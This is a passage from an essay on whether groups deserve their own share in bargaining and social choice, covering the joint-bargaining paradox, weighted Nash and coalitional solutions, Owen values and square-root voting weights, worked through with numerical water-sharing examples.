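Another reply separates what people want from what is good for them. *Should we all be welfare economists?*, an essay on Kaplow and Shavell's book on fairness, points out that people don't necessarily value maximum well-being above everything else. A villager might agree that the clinic would improve her life and still prefer to save the language. If enough of her neighbours feel the same way, not everybody prefers the clinic plan, and a planner who follows the villagers' preferences may well save the language. The planner doesn't need a separate group term to reach that choice, because the villagers' own preferences support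 it.

Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, responded to earlier versions of Kaplow and Shavell's argument by rejecting some of its technical conditions. If a rule doesn't have to be continuous, a planner can rank plans by the villagers' utilities and use the language only to break ties. The clinic plan then wins, so the conflict disappears. But the language hardly counts under this rule, because any benefit to every villager, however small, would outweigh it.

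Chang's main proposal, which is more generous, treats a fair outcome as something people are entitled to but can agree to give up. In the valley, the planner would keep the old-language school unless all 1,000 villagers preferred another plan. They all prefer the clinic plan, so the planner adopts it. Kaplow and Shavell object that under such a rule even a tiny saving in administrative costs can outweigh any amount of unfairness. Chang replies that this happens only when everyone agrees to give up the fair outcome.

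Oddly, the ranking of two plans can also depend on whether a third is possible. Suppose another plan would build a much bigger clinic but leave ten villagers worse off than the old-language school would. While the school is possible, the small clinic ranks above the big one, because only the small clinic makes everybody better off than the school would. If the last person able to teach the language dies, the school is no longer possible, and the big clinic might rank higher. Kaplow and Shavell call this dependence absurd, but Chang thinks it follows from taking people's entitlements seriously.

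The old-language school plays much the same role as a disagreement point in bargaining theory. So a group's claim could enter a bargain as something its members keep unless they all agree to give it up, rather than as an extra party or an extra term.

The last reply concerns what Kaplow and Shavell's result rules out. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) commented on it, and Kaplow and Shavell (2004) responded. Social choice theorists often use "welfarism" for two restrictions. The first requires a society's decisions to depend only on its members' utilities. The second forbids the method of deciding from varying between societies because of facts unrelated to welfare. Kaplow and Shavell agree that their result applies to the second restriction only with extra assumptions. They say they were aiming at the first, which all the usual notions of fairness violate.

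This allows facts about groups to affect the weights. A region could give each speaker of an endangered language a weight of 2 and everyone else a weight of 1, and add up utilities. With fixed positive weights, a plan that is better for everyone always scores higher. Kaplow and Shavell (2000) place no formal limit on the choice of weights, and mention a rule that gives more to Joe because he is tall. But the extra weight goes to the speakers, not their language, so if they prefer better roads, they will get those and the language may die anyway.

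### Counting the same care twice

Someone who rejects the Pareto principle still has a reason to be careful with G. People often care about the groups they belong to, and their utilities may already reflect this, so including G may count the same concern twice. Ronald Dworkin raised a version of this problem in the 1970s. He distinguished personal preferences, about what one enjoys oneself, from external preferences, about what other people get. In one of his examples, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. If some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes, the swimmers benefit from both their own preferences and their admirers'. Dworkin considered this a form of double counting.

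Suppose each of the valley's 1,000 villagers values the language's survival at 3 units and a new road at 4, and there is money for only one. The villagers' utilities add up to 3,000 for the language and 4,000 for the road, so the road wins. But if the planner adds another 3,000 "because the language matters to the community", the language wins by 6,000 to 4,000. The planner has then counted the villagers' care for the language twice and overruled all of them, since each prefers the road.

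Dworkin's remedy was to leave external preferences out of the calculation, but this can fail in the opposite direction. Suppose the road is worth only 2 units to each villager, and they care about the language only for the sake of later generations. The planner ignores that concern and builds the road, although everyone wanted to save the language. Dworkin had a reason to accept results like this, because some external preferences express contempt for other people and he didn't want those to influence policy. The principle of fairness that Chang uses as an example also depends on how far each option satisfies people's personal preferences.

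The two kinds of preference can be hard to separate. A grandmother who wants the children to learn her language may want it for their sake, but she may also want someone to talk to. In *Fairness Versus Welfare*, Kaplow and Shavell (2003) count a taste for fairness as part of a person's well-being but reject fairness as a separate principle. On that approach, each of the grandmother's reasons counts once, through her own well-being.

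A follower of Taylor could object that the villagers care about the language because they think it is valuable, so their care is evidence of its value, not the value itself. If so, including G doesn't count the same thing twice. But whoever sets G then needs a way to estimate the language's value that doesn't just measure how much the villagers care, and it's hard to see what that would be.

### Does being an agent earn a group a share?

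Some groups seem to have a stronger case for having interests of their own than a language does, because they can act. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organised group can itself be an agent that forms views, acts on them and corrects them when they conflict. The group's views can differ from those of most of its members, as the fishing cooperative's did when its majorities on separate questions contradicted each other.

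List and Pettit think a group's rights should depend on what is good for individuals, and they don't conclude that a group agent has interests of its own and deserves a share. Their view seems wise, because this kind of agent is easy to create. Ana, Ben and Carla could set up a company with aims and a constitution one day and another the next. If each company earned a share of the river, they could keep creating companies until little water was left for Dan.

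A company doesn't need a welfare of its own to have claims against those who break promises to it. A court can let it sue in order to protect its owners, workers and customers. This answers the possible objection that it is unfair to hold a company responsible for breaking its promises without giving it such claims.

### Agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit, who leads a complex systems research group at Charles University in Prague, thinks the mathematics for describing such groups is missing. His *Hierarchical Agency* (2024) is about agents ("superagents") that contain other agents ("subagents"), such as companies made up of departments and states made up of citizens. Kulveit counts a group as an agent if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts its behaviour well, a method the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance.

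Kulveit has three requirements for a good theory:

- Groups and members should be the same type of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
- The theory should be rich enough to describe real situations, including conflict between a group and its members.
- The objects should represent intentions in some way, so that the theory can describe what they believe and want.

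In the interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit tells Daniel Filan why existing theories don't satisfy him. Game theory works well for agents on the same level, such as two people or two countries. Social choice theory works up from members' preferences to a collective result, but it can't easily express a company wanting its employees to be more loyal. In markets, influence runs both ways between the market and its traders, but Kulveit thinks buying and selling is too narrow a form of interaction, and that weaker parts might lose out. He hopes to start from active inference, a theory from neuroscience that explains both perception and action as attempts to reduce prediction errors, though he says his group doesn't yet have the formalism it wants.

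Kulveit's most relevant example here is a cult. Its members approve of what they do, and their utility functions match what the cult wants, so a weighted sum of their utilities may look excellent. Kulveit thinks something has still gone wrong, because the members have lost some of their agency to the cult. If he's right, members' utilities can leave out something important, but what they leave out is a loss to the members, and adding a positive term for the cult would make the calculation worse. He contrasts the cult with a well-functioning family, which has some agency of its own and also leaves its members more able to pursue their aims.

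A reviewer commenting below Kulveit's post thought it worth asking when a system of agents counts as a single agent, but wasn't fully convinced by the hierarchical framing. The reviewer offered a toy model in which a set of agents has collective intent if some beliefs and some utility function would make its joint decision the single best one available. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin, and both toss. Each player's choice can make sense individually if each believes that the other's move depends on their own. But the pair has no collective intent, because tossing can't be their single best choice. Their tosses give four equally likely results, and whatever utilities one assigns to them, at least one result is at least as good as tossing, and the players could have chosen it directly.

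In this model, two players who both choose heads have collective intent, even if they have never met. The reviewer called the model extremely simplistic, but it shows that a group may have to do very little to fit a description that mentions goals. It would be strange to owe two strangers a third share, in addition to their individual shares, because they both chose heads.

Another commenter thought that dividing a single human mind into agents is possible but not very useful. A third pointed out that groups constantly form and dissolve, while game theory usually keeps the population fixed, and that countries and mobs seem less agent-like than people. Kulveit does not claim that a superagent must be powerful. In the discussion he gave the example of a university tea appreciation society, which has some agency but not much.

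In 2025 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued for a scale-free theory of agency, one that applies equally to parts of a person's mind, whole people, companies and civilisations. He says such a theory has to model internal conflict. He prefers to call the approach coalitional rather than hierarchical, because coalitions usually contain smaller coalitions, while a theory with three layers that do three different jobs would be hierarchical but not scale-free.

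The same equations will describe a nation, a household, Ana and the parts of Ana's mind if Ngo or Kulveit succeeds. If fitting those equations is what entitles Ana to a share, then the nation and the household deserve shares too, but so do the parts of her mind. Kulveit says his own liking for good tea could be modeled as an agent within him, and nobody thinks it should have its own seat in a negotiation. So either there are far more claimants than anyone supposed, or being an agent isn't what gives someone a claim.

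The second answer seems much more plausible. A newborn baby can't negotiate and has hardly any plans, but most people would say that it has a claim to water. It has a claim because things can go well or badly for it. The fishing cooperative is nearly the opposite case. Its chair can sign contracts and threaten to walk out, and a forecaster who ignored it would make bad predictions, but it may have no welfare beyond that of Ben, Carla and Emil. (Whether an ecosystem has interests is a separate question.)

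A bargaining problem mixes these two things because it uses one list of parties to determine both whose refusal can stop the deal and whose gains the solution tries to increase. Ana and Ben belong on the list for both purposes, but the cooperative may belong only for the first. If it controls the boats, a deal it rejects will probably fail, so anyone designing the bargain has to predict what it will accept. But the power to block a deal doesn't by itself give the cooperative a share of the water on top of what its members receive.

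## What happens to members' shares when they bargain as one party?

Even if a household earns no extra share for being a household, Ana and Ben could ask to negotiate as one party instead of two. The parties would then be the household, Carla and Dan, and under the Nash solution Ana and Ben would lose a third of their water.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

When the four people bargain for themselves, each gets 30 of the 120 units. If the household replaces Ana and Ben on the list, and its utility is the total water it receives, the rule multiplies three gains instead of four. The product is then largest when each party gets 40. If Ana and Ben split their 40 units evenly, they get 20 each. Carla and Dan each gain 10 units without doing anything.

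John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that people can be worse off bargaining as members of a group than bargaining alone. Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox, or the Harsanyi paradox. It seems paradoxical because people usually join unions and alliances to get better terms. The loss can be larger than in the water example. If a couple merged into one party in a negotiation among 100 people in identical positions, their combined share would fall from 2/100 to 1/99, a loss of almost half.

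If Carla and Dan merge as well, the two parties get 60 units each, and everyone is back to 30. But that arrangement isn't stable, because Ana and Ben could separate again and get 40 each, leaving Carla and Dan to share the remaining 40. Each pair does better by staying separate, whatever the other pair does.

Because of the paradox, a person can also gain by pretending to be more than one party. If Dan registered his left and right banks as separate parties, the five parties would get 24 units each, and Dan would get 48 in total. Whoever runs the process therefore has to control splitting as well as merging.

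The obvious fix is to give the household a weight of 2. Shares in the water example are proportional to weights, so the household gets 60 units, which again gives Ana and Ben 30 each. Carla and Dan also get 30 each.

### When nesting makes no difference

The repair works more generally if the household uses the right utility function. Instead of adding up its members' gains, it can take their geometric mean, which for two equal members is the square root of one gain times the other:

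household's utility = (Ana's gain)^½ × (Ben's gain)^½

If Ana gains 40 and Ben gains 10, the household's utility is 20. If they gain 25 each, their total gain is the same but the household's utility is 25, so this function favours an even split.

With a weight of 2, the household enters the main bargain as its utility squared. Squaring removes the square roots, and the product becomes

Ana's gain × Ben's gain × Carla's gain × Dan's gain

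which is exactly what the Nash solution maximises when the four bargain separately. The two procedures therefore choose the same outcome, whether the parties are dividing water or choosing between lotteries over dam sites.

The same argument works with unequal weights. Let the household have weight W in the main bargain, and let Ana and Ben have shares a and b of the weight inside it, with a + b = 1. The household's utility is then a weighted geometric mean, (Ana's gain)^a × (Ben's gain)^b. Raising it to the power W gives

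(Ana's gain)^(W × a) × (Ben's gain)^(W × b)

so Ana's effective weight is W × a and Ben's is W × b. If Ana and Ben would have had weights of their own as individuals, nesting changes nothing as long as W is the sum of those weights and each of them keeps the same proportion of it inside the household.

Instead of settling everything at once, the parties can agree on the household's total first and leave Ana and Ben to divide it later, provided everyone expects the couple to use the same product. But gains in both stages must be measured from the same disagreement point. If Ana has a better fallback in a quarrel with Ben than in the negotiation over the river, the couple's product is no longer a factor of the larger one, and the two stages may give a different result from a single negotiation.

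Someone who checks only the outer weights can miss inequality within a household. Suppose Ana and Ben's household has a weight of 2, as it should for two people, but Ana has three quarters of the weight inside it. Her effective weight is 1.5 and Ben's is 0.5, so she gets 45 units and he gets 15. Carla and Dan still get 30 each, so they have no reason to object.

When groups are nested, a member's effective weight is the product of the weights at each level. Suppose Ana and Ben's household joins with Carla to form a village, and the village bargains with Dan as an equal. The village gives equal weight to the household and Carla, and the household gives equal weight to Ana and Ben. Ana's effective weight is then 1 × ½ × ½, or a quarter, while Dan's is 1. Out of 120 units, Dan gets 60, Carla gets 30, and Ana and Ben get 15 each.

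Everyone treats the others at their own table equally, yet Dan gets four times as much as Ana. To restore 30 units each, the village needs a weight of 3, and the household needs two thirds of the weight inside the village. Ana's effective weight is then 3 × ⅔ × ½ = 1. Correcting only the top level would leave Ana and Ben each with less than Carla.

### When the household adds instead of multiplying

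The household might instead maximise the sum of its members' utilities, as it would under Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with equal weights. Suppose Ana now gets two units of utility from each unit of water, while Ben still gets one. The household has a weight of 2, so it receives 60 units of water. Moving a unit of water from Ben to Ana raises the sum of utilities by one, so Ana gets all 60.

The geometric mean is scale invariant, like the Nash solution, so Ana and Ben would still get 30 units each despite her higher numbers. The sum depends on comparing a unit of her utility with a unit of his, and here that comparison leaves Ben with no water. He would be no worse off if the negotiation failed, so he has no reason to support the household's position.

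Carla and Dan still get 30 units each in that example, but the household's choice can affect outsiders too. Suppose the pipe to Ana's field can carry only 40 units. A household that uses the geometric mean isn't affected, because Ana needs only 30. A household that maximises the sum gives Ana the first 40 units it receives, each of which adds two to its utility, but any further units have to go to Ben and add only one each. The weighted Nash solution then gives 40 units each to the household, Carla and Dan. Ben gets nothing, and the water he would have received under the geometric mean goes partly to Ana and partly to Carla and Dan.

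So the outer weight can't protect Ben by itself. The couple also need a fair rule for dividing the water between them.

### Four answers from bargaining theory

The water example shows that a weight of 2 removes the paradox, but it doesn't explain why a pair should have that weight. According to Anbarci and Sun, Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten worked out the weighted Nash solutions in 1972. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, connected the weights to the number of people on each side.

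Kalai's idea is to copy one of the parties. Suppose Ana and Dan are dividing 120 units between a pond on her land and a pond on his. With only the two of them, each pond gets 60. Now Ben moves in with Ana and enjoys her pond as much as she does. The symmetric Nash solution for the three people counts the gain from Ana's pond twice, once for each of them, and maximises

Ana's pond × Ana's pond × Dan's pond

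so her pond gets 80 units and Dan's gets 40. An observer who saw only two ponds would think that Ana's side had a weight of 2. No one had to choose that weight, because it came from treating three people symmetrically.

Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues treat a coalition as an institutional player that bargains with preferences built from its members' preferences. They do so in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, a working paper that preceded their 2004 article on the same problem. Their solution raises each member's gain to the power of one divided by the size of the member's group, then multiplies the results. Ana's and Ben's exponents are ½, while Carla's and Dan's are 1. Every group therefore has a total weight of 1, and Ana and Ben get 20 units each. Zhang (2009) points out in *A note on the group bargaining solution* that Xiaodong Zhang had proposed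 a similar solution in 1995.

One axiom behind Chae and Heidhues's 2004 solution says that a group of identical members can send one of them to bargain for all, and that each member must then get what the representative would get. Suppose Ana represents the household and has promised Ben the same amount as herself, so each unit for her uses two units of river water. Chae and Heidhues count her gain once in the product, which gives her and Ben 20 units each. In the same negotiation, Kalai's method would count it twice, once for Ana and once for Ben, and give them 30 each.

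Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues (2007) prove in *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* that the Chae–Heidhues solution is the only one that meets five conditions. Three are Nash's efficiency, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The fourth requires two members of the same group to get equal amounts if their positions are interchangeable. The fifth requires every group to get the same total, whatever its size, when the parties are simply dividing a fixed amount.

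The ordinary Nash solution meets all these conditions except the last, which makes groups equal. Someone who thinks Ana and Ben should keep their 30 units each can therefore reject that condition and accept the others. The condition seems natural if the groups are what matters, but much less so if Ana and Ben are two people who each need water and happen to share a kitchen.

Chae and Moulin (2004), in *Bargaining among Groups*, leave room for both views. They use a consistency axiom and a few other conditions to derive a family of solutions in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its size raised to some power α, where α is zero or more. In the water example, with Ana and Ben splitting their share evenly, different values of α give the following results:

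| α | Household's weight | Ana and Ben each get | Carla and Dan each get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 | 40 |
| ½ | about 1.4 | about 25 | about 35 |
| 1 | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 20 |

In this example, Ana and Ben get less water by bargaining together if α is below 1, more if it is above 1, and the same amount if it equals 1. That's a good reason to choose α = 1 if people can form groups at will, though there may be reasons to give small groups more weight per head.

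Bergantiños and colleagues argue that the paradox matters less when the groups are fixed and members can't leave. Their example is a group of countries, each made up of local governments, bargaining over greenhouse gas emissions. A local government can't improve its position by leaving its country. But its people may still get less because they live in a country with many other local governments, and this problem is, if anything, more serious when they can't leave.

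### The right to talk

Chae and Heidhues also offered an explanation of the paradox. When several people become a single bargainer, their separate rights to talk become one, and this helps everyone outside the group. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, defines the right to talk as the right to make a proposal.

Bergantiños and colleagues describe a negotiation in which this happens. A lottery first picks one of the groups, with equal chances, and then one of its members, who proposes a division of the water. If everyone else accepts, the negotiation ends. If anyone refuses, the process starts again with some fixed probability. Otherwise the talks end and everyone gets nothing.

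Suppose that after a refusal there is a 90% chance of another round and a 10% chance that everyone gets nothing. When Ana and Ben form a household, Ana makes the proposal one sixth of the time, because the household is picked one third of the time and she proposes in half of those cases. In equilibrium, she and Ben expect 20 units each from a new round, while Carla and Dan expect 40 each. Ana and Ben therefore accept any offer of at least 18, which is 90% of 20, and Carla and Dan accept at least 36. If Ana makes the proposal, she offers Ben 18 units and the other two 36 each, and keeps 30. When anyone else makes it, she gets 18, so she averages 20 units overall.

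Carla makes the proposal one third of the time, keeps 48 units when she does, and averages 40 overall. If all four bargained separately, each would have a one-quarter chance of making the proposal and would get 30 on average. Ana and Ben are as good at negotiating as before they moved in together, but they do worse because they have fewer chances to make an offer that others would rather accept than risk a breakdown.

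In Vidal-Puga's version, each group first agrees on a proposal internally. A lottery then picks one proposal for the other groups to vote on, with each group's chance proportional to its size. The household's proposal has a one-half chance of being picked, and Ana has a one-half chance of having made it. She therefore has a one-quarter chance of making the chosen proposal, the same as if she had bargained alone. In the water example, this brings her share back to 30.

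Vidal-Puga (2012), the published version of the paper, reports that the paradox disappears for all convex games, which are cooperative games where a player always adds at least as much to a large group as to a smaller group inside it. The water example is convex because nobody adds anything until the last of the four people joins. The convexity condition matters because in some cooperative games a subset of the players can get what they want without the rest.

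### Who can act without whom?

In 1977, Guillermo Owen proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game whose players have already formed groups. His rule, the Owen value, adapts the Shapley value to account for those groups. Hart's *Axiomatic Approaches to Coalitional Bargaining* distinguishes cooperative games from all-or-nothing bargaining.

The Owen value counts only the orders in which members of the same group join one after another. If Ana and Ben are a household and Carla is on her own, Carla may join before or after them but not between them. That leaves four of the six possible orders.

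Suppose the three people can obtain a fixed amount of water only if enough of them take part. The person who brings the group to the required number adds the whole amount. The table shows which person this is when all three must agree and when any two are enough.

| Order of joining | If all three must agree | If any two suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla | Carla | Ben |
| Ben, Ana, Carla | Carla | Ana |
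| Carla, Ana, Ben | Ben | Ana |
| Carla, Ben, Ana | Ana | Ben |

Ana and Ben would get a third each if they bargained separately, whether a deal needed all three people to agree or only two. When they merge and all three must agree, they get a quarter each and Carla gets half, so the joint-bargaining paradox occurs again. When any two suffice, merging helps them, because they get half each and Carla gets nothing.

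The difference is who can block a deal. If all three must agree, each has a veto before Ana and Ben merge. Afterwards, Ana and Ben share one veto, while Carla keeps hers. If any two can make a deal, no one can block it alone. But once Ana and Ben act together, they can block any deal and make one without Carla.

*The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) explains the Owen value as applying the Shapley value twice. The first application divides the proceeds between the groups. The second divides each group's share among its members, taking into account what each member could have obtained from the outside groups if the other members had stayed away. If any two can reach an agreement without the third, Ana could have joined Carla and expected half, and so could Ben. If all three must agree, neither Ana nor Ben could have obtained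 anything without the other. Their positions are equal in both cases, so they split the household's share evenly.

This second step matters when the members bring different things. In the earlier example of the pump and the two cans of fuel, the pump owner had a Shapley value of 40 and each fuel owner had 10. If the two fuel owners merge, the pump owner can no longer turn to one when the other refuses a deal. Under the Owen value, her share falls to 30 and theirs rise to 15 each.

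If the pump owner instead merges with one of the fuel owners, the pair get all 60 units because they no longer need the other can. The pump owner gets 45 and her partner gets 15, which is 5 more each than without the merger. The farmer they left out gets nothing.

The voting rule alone may not predict the effect of a merger, because smaller changes can matter too. Vidal-Puga discusses an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis (2003), in which two traders can form a group and bargain with a third. Without the third, the two can produce goods worth a total of 2.5 when they both know all the relevant facts. In that case, merging raises each one's share under the Owen value from about 1.22 to 1.25.

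If each trader has private information, the pair can produce only 2 by themselves, because neither can trust the other to report that information honestly. The other combinations produce the same amounts as before. Merging now lowers each trader's share from about 1.14 to 1.125, because more of what the pair can earn depends on the third trader, and they bargain over that part as one party instead of two. If bargaining weights are based on group size, merging raises their shares to about 1.17 each.

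Real unions may face similar problems. Upmann and Müller (2013), in *The Structure of Firm-Specific Labour Unions*, model two types of worker who can form one joint union or two separate ones. Using a weighted Nash solution, they find that at least one type does better with separate unions than with a joint one. This doesn't show that workers are better off without unions.

Another way to account for what subgroups can do on their own is to keep every person as a party and restrict the possible deals. Vohra and Ray (2025), in *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, maximise the product of individuals' gains but require the result to respect groups' outside options. These options limit which outcomes are possible, but the rule doesn't subtract them as disagreement points when calculating gains.

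The four-person water example illustrates the difference. Suppose Ana and Ben could obtain 50 units together without the others, but neither could obtain any alone. They already get 60 between them in the Nash solution, so the threat changes nothing. If they could obtain 80 units, the solution would have to give them at least that much, and they would get 40 each, leaving 20 each for Carla and Dan.

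If the household instead became a party with a disagreement point of 80 and a weight of 1, it would keep the 80 units and get a third of the other 40, for a total of about 93. Carla and Dan would get only about 13 each. The approach of Vohra and Ray seems more reasonable if the aim is to stop Ana and Ben from leaving. Under it, they already receive as much as they could get elsewhere, and being able to leave doesn't entitle them to a further share of the rest.

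### Paying for members who add nothing

Weights based on size remove the paradox in convex games, but they can also let a group gain by recruiting members who contribute nothing. Suppose Carla and Dan can obtain 120 units by opening a sluice together, and neither can open it alone. They get 60 each. Dan then forms a group with his cousin, who owns nothing and can't help with the sluice.

Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga compare the Owen value with two alternatives that weight each group by its size. One, proposed by Levy and McLean in 1989, keeps a group's weight fixed when it works out what the members could have obtained without one another. The other, which is Vidal-Puga's, reduces the weight as members leave. With the cousin in Dan's group, the three rules give the following shares:

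| Rule | Carla | Dan | Cousin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owen value | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Size weights that stay fixed | 40 | 80 | 0 |
| Size weights that fall as members leave | 40 | 70 | 10 |

Under either size-weighted rule, Carla loses a third of her water because Dan recruits a cousin who has nothing to do with the sluice. If he recruited nine cousins, she would keep only about 11 units.

Vidal-Puga defends this kind of result with an example from Sergiu Hart and Mordecai Kurz. Someone who says "I will have to check this with my wife/husband" may get better terms, because the other side has to convince two people. Konrad and Cusack (2012) offer some support for the idea. In their model, a group that needs unanimous consent can gain bargaining power against an outsider when the parties don't know everything about one another, but the negotiation is also more likely to fail.

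But if Carla really has to convince the cousin, the cousin isn't useless. Dan can't open the sluice without the cousin's approval, and the description of the game should include that fact. If the cousin has no veto and Carla knows it, Dan's remark is a bluff. A formal process could then end up giving Dan water for a threat he can't carry out.

If the cousin still needs water, a fair process should count her whether or not she bargains with Dan, and 40 units each might be the right answer. The problem with the size-weighted rules here is that her presence also raises Dan's share. Under the Levy–McLean rule, he gets 20 more units and she gets nothing.

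### Groups inside groups

Eyal Winter extended the Owen value to several levels of groups in 1989. His levels value uses only the arrival orders in which the members of each group, at every level, arrive one after another. It requires each person to belong to exactly one group at each level, so Ben couldn't belong to both the household and the fishing cooperative if they were on the same level.

In the earlier example, Ana and Ben form a household, the household and Carla form a village, and Dan stays outside. Dan may arrive before or after the whole village. Inside the village, Carla may arrive before or after the household, and inside the household, either Ana or Ben may arrive first. This leaves eight of the 24 possible orders.

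If all four people must take part to obtain the 120 units, the last to arrive adds all 120. Dan is last in four of the eight orders, Carla in two, and Ana and Ben in one each. If any three people are enough, the third to arrive adds all 120. Ana and Ben are each third in three orders, Carla in two, and Dan in none.

| Person | No groups, either rule | Village, all four must agree | Village, any three suffice |
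|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Ben | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Carla | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Dan | 30 | 60 | 0 |

When all four must agree, their shares are the same as in the nested Nash bargain with equal weights at each level. Bergantiños and colleagues prove a match of this kind for a single level of groups, where several extensions of the Owen value reduce to the Chae–Heidhues solution if a deal needs everyone's consent.

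When the agreement of any three people is enough, Ana and Ben gain the most from the same structure that lost them half their water when everyone had to agree. The village no longer needs Dan's consent to obtain the water, so his share falls from half to none. Carla can't replace Ana or Ben by making a separate deal with Dan and the other member of the couple, because the village bargains as a single party.

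## How much weight should groups of different sizes have?

Chae and Moulin leave open how fast a group's weight should rise with its size. The best-known compromise between equal weights and weights proportional to membership is the square root of size (α = ½), which gives a bigger group more total weight but less weight per member.

Suppose three nations with 1, 4 and 9 million people are dividing €420 million. They get nothing without an agreement, and each will share its money equally among its citizens. If each nation's utility is the money it receives, the weighted Nash solution divides the money in proportion to the weights.

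| Weights | Nation of 1 million | Nation of 4 million | Nation of 9 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (1, 1, 1) | €140m (€140 a head) | €140m (€35 a head) | €140m (about €16 a head) |
| Square root (1, 2, 3) | €70m (€70 a head) | €140m (€35 a head) | €210m (about €23 a head) |
| Proportional (1, 4, 9) | €30m (€30 a head) | €120m (€30 a head) | €270m (€30 a head) |

Proportional weights seem the obvious choice here because they give every citizen the same amount. Square-root weights give someone in the smallest nation three times as much as someone in the largest. But the case for square-root weights came from a different problem, how to run a vote.

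### Penrose's square-root rule

*On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (2012) recounts that Lionel Penrose published his argument in 1946, during the debate over what should replace the League of Nations. He considered two-stage votes, in which citizens vote yes or no within their own nation and a delegate then casts the nation's vote in a council. He wanted every citizen to have the same chance of deciding the final result.

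Take one nation with an odd number of voters, n. A voter decides the nation's vote only if everyone else splits evenly. Suppose all of them vote independently and are equally likely to choose yes or no, as if they were tossing coins. With three voters, the other two split evenly half the time. With five, the other four split evenly in 6 of 16 equally likely cases, or three eighths of the time. For large n, the chance is approximately

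√(2 / (π × n))

That's about 1 in 1,250 for a million voters, 1 in 2,500 for four million and 1 in 3,750 for nine million. Quadrupling the electorate only halves the chance, because the typical gap between the two sides grows with the square root of the number of voters.

A citizen decides the final result if she decides her nation's vote and her nation decides the council's vote. Her chance of deciding the result is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second. For citizens of all three nations to have the same chance, the nations' chances of deciding the council's vote must be in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3.

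Giving the delegates 1, 2 and 3 votes doesn't give their nations voting power in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3. If a proposal needs more than half of the six votes, it passes only when the largest nation and at least one other support it. The largest nation's vote therefore decides the outcome in three of the four possible combinations of the other nations' votes, but each smaller nation's vote does so in only one of four. The resulting ratio is 1 to 1 to 3, and no other threshold produces 1 to 2 to 3 either.

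This is less of a problem when there are many nations. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) reports that a suitable threshold makes each nation's chance of being decisive almost exactly proportional to the square root of its population. Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski proposed a formula for that threshold, which gives about 62% of the total weight for the EU's 2026 populations. In *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems*, Grimmett (2018) found that a range of thresholds works about equally well, and he would leave the choice to politicians.

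### People don't vote by tossing coins

In the UK's 2016 referendum on EU membership, about 33.6 million people cast valid votes. If each of them had decided by tossing a coin, the winning side's lead would have averaged about 4,600 votes. Leave won by about 1.27 million votes, which most people considered close.

Voters watch the same news and live through the same recessions, so their votes move together. Grimmett models this by giving every citizen the same probability of voting yes, which varies from one vote to the next. If that probability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a citizen's chance of being decisive is one divided by the number of voters. Nations of 1, 4 and 9 million people then need chances of being decisive in the ratio 1 to 4 to 9 for their citizens to have equal influence.

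In another version, the probability of voting yes is always either one third or two thirds, so an exact tie among the other voters becomes very unlikely. One person's chance of being decisive is about 1 in 4,500 with 101 voters and about 1 in 2.3 million with 201. Equal influence would require the larger group to be decisive in the council about 500 times as often as the smaller one, though it has only twice as many people. Nobody would design a council that way, which suggests that an equal chance of casting the deciding vote isn't always a sensible aim.

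Grimmett also considers conditional influence, which is the probability that yes wins when a given citizen votes yes, minus the probability that yes wins when she votes no. It doesn't require her vote to be decisive, and it rises with how often she is on the winning side. For all large populations, it is close to one half in the first version of his model and one third in the second. He proves that a nation's average winning margin equals its population times its conditional influence. If weights should match average margins, as another line of argument suggests, both versions lead to weights proportional to population.

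These are mathematical examples, so they can't show which pattern real voters follow. Grimmett calls the assumptions behind the square-root system "arguably fragile and unrealistic", but says he has nothing better to offer.

### What a nation's people stand to gain or lose

The argument from average margins comes from Barberà and Jackson's *On the Weights of Nations* (2006). They look for the voting rule that maximises the total expected utility of all citizens, and don't try to equalise their influence.

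Suppose a nation votes yes with 62% of its people in favour and 38% against. If everyone cares equally, the losses of the 38% against cancel out the gains of an equal number in favour, leaving a surplus equal to 24% of the population. The council sees only the yes vote, so it has to use the average surplus it would expect when that nation votes yes. Barberà and Jackson prove that this expected surplus is the best weight, provided that preferences are independent across nations.

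In their example, two nations have one citizen each and a third has three. Each citizen picks a side by coin toss, gaining 1 if that side wins and losing 1 if it loses. The third nation's citizens all agree a quarter of the time, giving its majority a surplus of 3, and split two to one the rest of the time, giving a surplus of 1. The average surplus is 1.5, so the best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5. Any two nations can then outvote the other, and the citizens' total expected utility is 1.75. Proportional weights of 1, 1 and 3 would let the third nation decide every vote and lower the total to 1.5.

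Real populations contain farmers, trade unionists and other blocs whose members tend to want the same things. Barberà and Jackson therefore let each bloc act like one coin-tossing voter, and consider two possibilities:

- If blocs have a fixed size, a larger nation has more of them. The average surplus then grows roughly with the square root of population. With blocs of one million, Germany's 83 blocs give it a weight of 7.3 and France's 59 give it 6.2.
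- If every nation has the same number of blocs, the blocs are bigger in larger nations. The average surplus is then the same fraction of each population, so weights are proportional.

The British referendum can't show which is right. If voters voted in about 33 blocs of a million, leads of four or five million would be normal, and the square root could still hold. A better test would compare percentage margins across nations. If blocs have a fixed size, the typical percentage margin in a nation of nine million should be about a third of that in a nation of one million, whereas if the number of blocs is fixed, the two should be about the same.

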